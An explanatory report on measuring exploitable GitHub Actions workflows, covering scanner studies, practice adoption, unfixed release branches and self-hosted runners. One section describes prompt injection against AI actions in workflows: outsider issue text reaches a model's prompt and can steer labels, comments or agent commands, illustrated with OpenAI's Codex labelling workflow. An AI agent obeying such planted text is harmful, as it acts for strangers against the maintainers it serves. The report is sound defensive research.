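In 2023, Muralee and colleagues published ARGUS, a scanner that traces text from outsiders through a workflow to see whether it reaches a command. This method, called taint analysis, avoids flagging text that the workflow never executes. They examined more than 2.7 million workflows from a million repositories and found serious injection flaws in 4,307, or about 0.16%. That is roughly 150 times lower than the 23.7%, mainly because they counted only code injection, not every way to attack a workflow.

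### Precautions that projects don't take

Kubo and colleagues measured how many projects follow GitHub's security advice. In June 2025, they downloaded 338,812 public repositories, all with at least ten stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and at least one workflow. They checked five recommended practices, leaving out of each check the repositories to which that practice didn't apply.

| Practice | Repositories where it applies | Share that follow it |
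|---|---|---|
| Keeping text from GitHub events out of shell commands | 43,516 | 52.9% |
| Fixing other people's actions to an exact commit, or to a tag from a verified creator | 233,124 | 16.2% |
| Using Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, to keep actions current | 332,928 | 10.7% |
| Naming the people who must review particular files | 338,812 | 7.1% |
| Running Scorecard, a tool that rates a project's security | 338,812 | 0.6% |

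Only the first practice directly blocks an attack in this report's cases that starts with an outsider's text. In 20,511 repositories, or 6.1% of the whole sample, at least one step put event text straight into a command. Many of these can't be exploited, because the text may be a harmless value such as a pull request's number, or the job may have no secrets or run only when a maintainer pushes a change. But the count leaves out commands that use a pull request's branch name taken from outside the event data.

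Each additional workflow file lowered a project's odds of following this practice by 2.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 24%. This is partly because a single unsafe step was enough for a repository to fail, and more files give more chances for one. The effect matters for machine learning because large frameworks such as PyTorch have dozens of workflows.

Kubo and colleagues also surveyed 102 developers about why they didn't follow the advice. Many had never heard of it. Of those who didn't follow the least familiar practice, 71.6% were unaware of it. About a quarter mentioned the work of maintaining it.

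Kaspersky's review covered about 130,000 workflows and found more than 250,000 departures from recommended settings. Kaspersky rated 59.8% of these as low risk, 39.8% as medium and 0.4%, or about 1,000, as high. It separately reported critical flaws in eight of 30,000 repositories. Only 10% of the repositories raised no concerns, so the same scan could be reported as finding a problem in 90% of projects or a critical one in 0.03%.

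Kaspersky warns that these departures aren't vulnerabilities on their own. It doesn't explain what makes a flaw critical, and the rules are part of a product it sells, so other researchers can't easily check the eight it rated critical. Kaspersky also chose the repositories with the most stars, where the obvious flaws may already be gone because more people look at the workflows and bounty hunters have more reason to search them.

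### Scanners that disagree

Any scanner-based count of exploitable workflows depends on what the scanner's developers chose to flag. In *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026) ran nine free scanners on the same 2,722 workflows. The workflows came from 388 popular repositories owned by nine large technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Five of the scanners check for injection, and four of those five also check for dangerous use of triggers such as pull_request_target.

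| Scanner | Workflows flagged for injection | Workflows flagged for a risky trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 5 (0.2%) | 11 (0.4%) |
| actionlint | 21 (0.8%) | Not checked |
| poutine | 61 (2.2%) | 112 (4.1%) |
| Semgrep | 128 (4.7%) | 10 (0.4%) |
| zizmor | 432 (15.9%) | 184 (6.8%) |

zizmor flags injection in 86 times as many workflows as Scorecard does, because it flags almost any placeholder in text that the runner executes, while Scorecard looks for a few clearly dangerous patterns. zizmor also flags a workflow that uses pull_request_target even if it only adds labels. poutine looks for a dangerous trigger combined with a risky later step, which is closer to a pwn request.

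Fares and colleagues labelled 54 of the workflows by hand to check the scanners' warnings. They calculated each scanner's precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) and recall (the share of real weaknesses that it found). Across the seven types of weakness that both scanners cover, zizmor had a precision of 0.23 and a recall of 0.59, while poutine had a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.11. An absence of poutine warnings is therefore little evidence that a project is safe, and a project that gets ten warnings from zizmor may have only two real problems.

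These two measures can be used to correct a raw count:

real weaknesses ≈ warnings × precision ÷ recall

Semgrep gave 255 injection warnings on the full set, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.57 on the labelled files. Multiplying the warnings by the precision and dividing by the recall gives about 327 real weaknesses. This estimate is rough because the labelled files contained just 14 injection weaknesses, in five workflows, and the researchers had picked the files for variety instead of at random. The estimate also counts flaws in the files whether or not an outsider could gain anything from them.

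Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, also tested zizmor and found a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 99.1% on 200 randomly chosen files. The results differ partly because the 0.23 excludes warnings about actions without a fixed version, none of which Fares and colleagues found to be false. Ma and colleagues judged every warning, and they used a newer version of the scanner.

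The two teams probably also defined a correct warning differently, which would explain how careful reviewers could get such different results with the same tool. For example, if a file has no permissions list, a warning about the missing list is accurate, but a reviewer may still decide that the job has no more access than it needs. Neither figure is the share of warnings that an attacker could use.

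### Old flaws on release branches

Many projects keep a separate branch for each older version they still support. Ma and colleagues studied whether security fixes to workflows reached those branches. They used zizmor to find 69,865 fixes in the histories of 24,238 projects, then checked 474,490 release branches in June 2026.

The old weakness was still present on 47.3% of the branches. Another 36.1% didn't contain the workflow file, so the share was 74.0% among branches that did. A few projects weigh heavily in these figures, with two accounting for 5,730 of the vulnerable branches. 29.6% of the projects had at least one branch that never received the fix.

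| Weakness fixed on the default branch | Still present on release branches with the file |
|---|---|
| Action without a fixed version | 91.6% |
| Excessive token permissions | 81.7% |
| Script injection | 66.4% |
| Dangerous trigger | 33.0% |

An outsider with only a new GitHub account can't start most of these old workflows. GitHub now takes workflows for pull_request_target, issues and comments only from the default branch, so these events don't trigger an unsafe copy on a release branch. An intruder with a stolen write token may still be able to run other old workflows.

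The first row is more serious in practice because it doesn't require an attacker to choose the branch. If a maintainer builds a release from an old branch and somebody has moved an action's version tag to malicious code, as happened with trivy-action, the build runs that code. The 47.3% is best read as a measure of exposure to dependency attacks and of the damage an intruder could do, not as a rate of pwn requests.

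When maintainers carried a fix over to another branch more than a day after the original fix, the median delay was 243 days. Ma and colleagues reported 176 unfixed cases to projects, each with a suggested patch. Maintainers confirmed 44, declined 62 and didn't reply to the other 70. In 34 of the declined cases, they no longer planned to support the branch, and in 22 they thought the weakness didn't apply. These answers suggest that many of the unfixed cases are on branches that are no longer maintained, although in a sample of 600 release branches, 53.7% of the vulnerable ones had received a commit within two years.

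### Workflows that call AI models

The February 2026 attack on ambient-code's AI reviewer raised the question of how many workflows let a stranger influence a model. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed answer in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. From 10,792 repositories, they collected 13,392 workflows that used a prepackaged AI action. These actions send a prompt to a language model, and some also let the model edit files, run commands or post comments.

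The researchers looked for two flaws. In 103 of the confirmed cases, an outsider's text reached the prompt of an agent that could act on it directly. In 419 cases, the text could influence a model's answer, which a later step used in a command or another operation. Some workflows had both flaws.

OpenAI's repository for its coding agent Codex had an example of both. A workflow that anyone could start pasted the title and text of each new issue into a prompt and asked the model to choose labels. A second job then applied those labels to the issue. An outsider who wrote instructions in the issue might therefore have chosen the labels or affected what the agent did.

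Wang and colleagues built a taint-analysis tool that follows text into a prompt and out through the model's answer. The tool found such a path in 881 workflows, but in 362 of them an effective check on who could start the job blocked it. The researchers reviewed the remaining 519 by hand and confirmed 496, a precision of 95.6%. The confirmed cases make up 3.7% of the sample.

The 3.7% covers only repositories with an AI action. Workflows that never call a model can't have this flaw, so its rate across all GitHub workflows could be far lower. The researchers also left out ordinary script injection, cache poisoning and other attacks that don't involve a model, so the figure doesn't measure how common those flaws are.

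Even within the sample, rates vary widely around the average. The table compares the number of confirmed cases for five actions with the number of workflows that used each one.

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| Anthropic's claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
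| OpenAI's codex-action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

Nearly four-fifths of the cases involved ai-inference, which returns text and has no setting to restrict who may use it. Without the workflows that use this action, the rate would fall from 3.7% to about 0.8%. Many of the affected projects may have copied the same example. Seven of the 26 cases for which Wang and colleagues list a response from the maintainers were in files named summary.yml in unrelated repositories. Unlike ai-inference, claude-code-action and codex-action include controls on who may start the agent. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions the researchers examined had such controls.

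"Exploitable" also covers a wide range of harm. Wang and colleagues judged the cases by reading the workflows, without attacking them. In 61.9% of the confirmed cases, the outsider might be able to run commands or use the agent's tools. In others, the worst result might be a misleading label or comment. Some of the workflows may never run. Of the 343 previously unreported cases, the researchers prioritized the 187 in repositories with at least one star or a record of a successful run. The other 156 were apparently in repositories with neither.

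They also missed some cases. They checked 400 warnings that four other scanners gave but their own tool did not, and found 13 real flaws. If that rate held for all such warnings, they would have missed up to about 190 cases, which would raise the 3.7% to about 5.1%. The true correction is probably smaller because the other scanners often flag the same workflow, but there may also be flaws that none of the tools detect.

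The researchers sent maintainers detailed reports for 85 cases and received 26 replies, and the maintainers accepted or fixed 24. For another 102 cases, the researchers couldn't find a private way to report the flaw.

### What a workflow file doesn't show

A scanner can read every line of a workflow and still lack the facts that decided the attacks on PyTorch, TensorFlow and DeepSpeed.

| Missing fact | What it decides | Public evidence |
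|---|---|---|
| The approval gate's setting | Whether an outsider's test starts without a maintainer's consent | How GitHub treated earlier pull requests |
| The organisation's or repository's default token permissions | What a job can change if its workflow has no permissions list | The job's log |
| Whether a runner keeps its state | Whether an intruder can wait there for another job | Runner names and clean-up messages in logs |
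| The runner's network access | Which internal systems an intruder can reach | Usually none |

These gaps can make a safe project look unsafe. Scorecard gave permission warnings for 1,600 of the 2,722 workflows in Fares and colleagues' comparison, often because a file had no general permissions list. If an organisation has made tokens read-only by default, many of those workflows can't change anything.

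Scans can also miss unsafe projects. If an outsider can reach a GPU server by editing a workflow file's runner labels in a pull request, the dangerous line appears only in the outsider's copy of the file, so a scan of the project's own files should find nothing wrong.

Kubo and colleagues left out six of the 16 practices GitHub recommends because they couldn't tell from public data whether a project followed them. They found low rates for the five practices they measured, but projects may have done better or worse on the rest.

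A workflow file also doesn't show that anyone uses the workflow. Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman (2026), in *Beyond the YAML File*, returned to a set of repositories that earlier researchers had chosen because they had records of past runs. Of the 946 that were still public, only 765 had any records at the end of 2024. GitHub deletes old records, so the other 181 may have been inactive for a while. They also found workflows that maintainers had disabled without deleting the file, which a file scan would count the same as active ones.

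### Counting runners from their logs

Gato, the search tool that Khan helped write, fills part of this gap by reading the logs of past runs. It first looks for workflow files that seem to use self-hosted runners, then downloads logs from recent jobs. GitHub records the runner's name in these logs, along with the machine's name if the runner is self-hosted.

The logs can show what the workflow file does not. A workflow may choose its runner through a variable or a custom label, so the words "self-hosted" never appear in the file. Another may request a self-hosted machine that the project removed years ago. A log proves that a particular machine ran a job. It also lists the permissions of the job's token and contains the signs that Khan used to tell whether a machine keeps its state.

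Gato can still miss machines. GitHub normally deletes logs after 90 days, so a server that the maintainers use twice a year for speed tests may not appear in any remaining log. A job's log also won't show which other runners the repository could use, the rules for its runner groups, or what the machine can reach on its network.

Fares and colleagues compared no tools that read these logs. They excluded Gato-X, a later version of Gato, because they considered it a tool for simulating attacks. That was reasonable for a comparison of file scanners, but the best-documented scanner results therefore provide almost no information about self-hosted runners.

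Accounts of Khan and Stawinski's research have put the number of public repositories exposed through self-hosted runners in the thousands. That scale is plausible, since 2,000 repositories would be only 0.6% of the 338,812 in Kubo and colleagues' sample alone. But a stranger can't necessarily take over a repository just because it uses a self-hosted runner, and the number that could be taken over depends on several rates that nobody has measured.

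Suppose 2% of the repositories in that sample use self-hosted runners, half of those have a runner that keeps its state, and 60% of that half let previous contributors start jobs without approval. About 2,030 repositories would then be open to an attack like the one on PyTorch. If only 0.5% use self-hosted runners, the total falls to about 510. All three rates are assumptions, and both totals exclude repositories with fewer than ten stars.

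Khan and Stawinski's dozens of bounty reports are firmer evidence, but they support a smaller number. Because the two chose high-paying targets, their results can't be extrapolated to all of GitHub. Until someone publishes a list of projects and the criteria used to compile it, "thousands" is best treated as an informed estimate of how many might be exposed.

### Machine learning projects on their own

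There appears to be no published count of exploitable workflows for machine learning projects alone. The nearest substitutes are studies of Python, the main language for such projects. In *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025) compared Python, Java and C++ projects, including 4,428 in Python, and found weaker security practices in the Python ones. But many Python projects have nothing to do with machine learning, and some machine learning compilers are mostly C++. The study measured precautions, such as permissions lists and fixed versions, and didn't test whether the workflows were exploitable.

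Fares and colleagues didn't report results for machine learning separately. Their company sample includes repositories from NVIDIA and Meta's research division, but not from the organisations that hold PyTorch and TensorFlow. Wang and colleagues' list of accepted reports has two clear machine learning examples: nnU-Net, which outlines structures in medical images, and XTuner, a toolkit for adapting language models. In both projects, an outsider's text could reach Claude until the maintainers fixed the flaw. These two cases show that the problem exists in the field, but not how common it is.

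A proper count would start with a list of machine learning projects chosen without regard to whether they look vulnerable. The list could include PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, plus all public repositories whose packages depend on them and that have run a workflow in the past three months. Researchers could then draw projects from it at random. They would also need a comparison group of projects outside machine learning with similar age, popularity and numbers of workflows, because a larger repository has more chances to contain a mistake.

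The sample would have to be fairly large. If 1% of projects were exploitable, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, and the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. If a sample of 100 contained no exploitable projects, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

Huang, da Costa and colleagues found that few workflows need a GPU, even in machine learning projects, so a small random sample would contain few GPU machines, which matter most. Researchers could deliberately include more projects with GPU tests and give each one less weight when calculating the overall rate. They would also have to cover tests on services such as Buildkite, or they would miss most of vLLM's hardware.

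For each project, they would need to make the following checks:

1. Scan the workflows with at least two tools, and have two people review every warning about injection or a risky trigger.
2. Read recent logs to find self-hosted runners, signs that they keep their state, and the permissions of the tokens that pass through them.
3. Ask the maintainers for the approval setting, the default token permissions and the rules for each runner group.
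4. Ask whoever operates each machine, which may be a donor, how they clean it between jobs and what it can reach on the network.
5. With the owner's consent, send a harmless job from an outside account to confirm that the route works.

Some maintainers wouldn't answer, and those with poor security might be the least willing to, so the researchers could publish a range. The lower figure would count only confirmed cases, and the upper figure would add every project whose public files and logs suggest an attack route that nobody has ruled out. The researchers should also report separately how many routes lead only to a test machine and how many lead to credentials that can publish a release.
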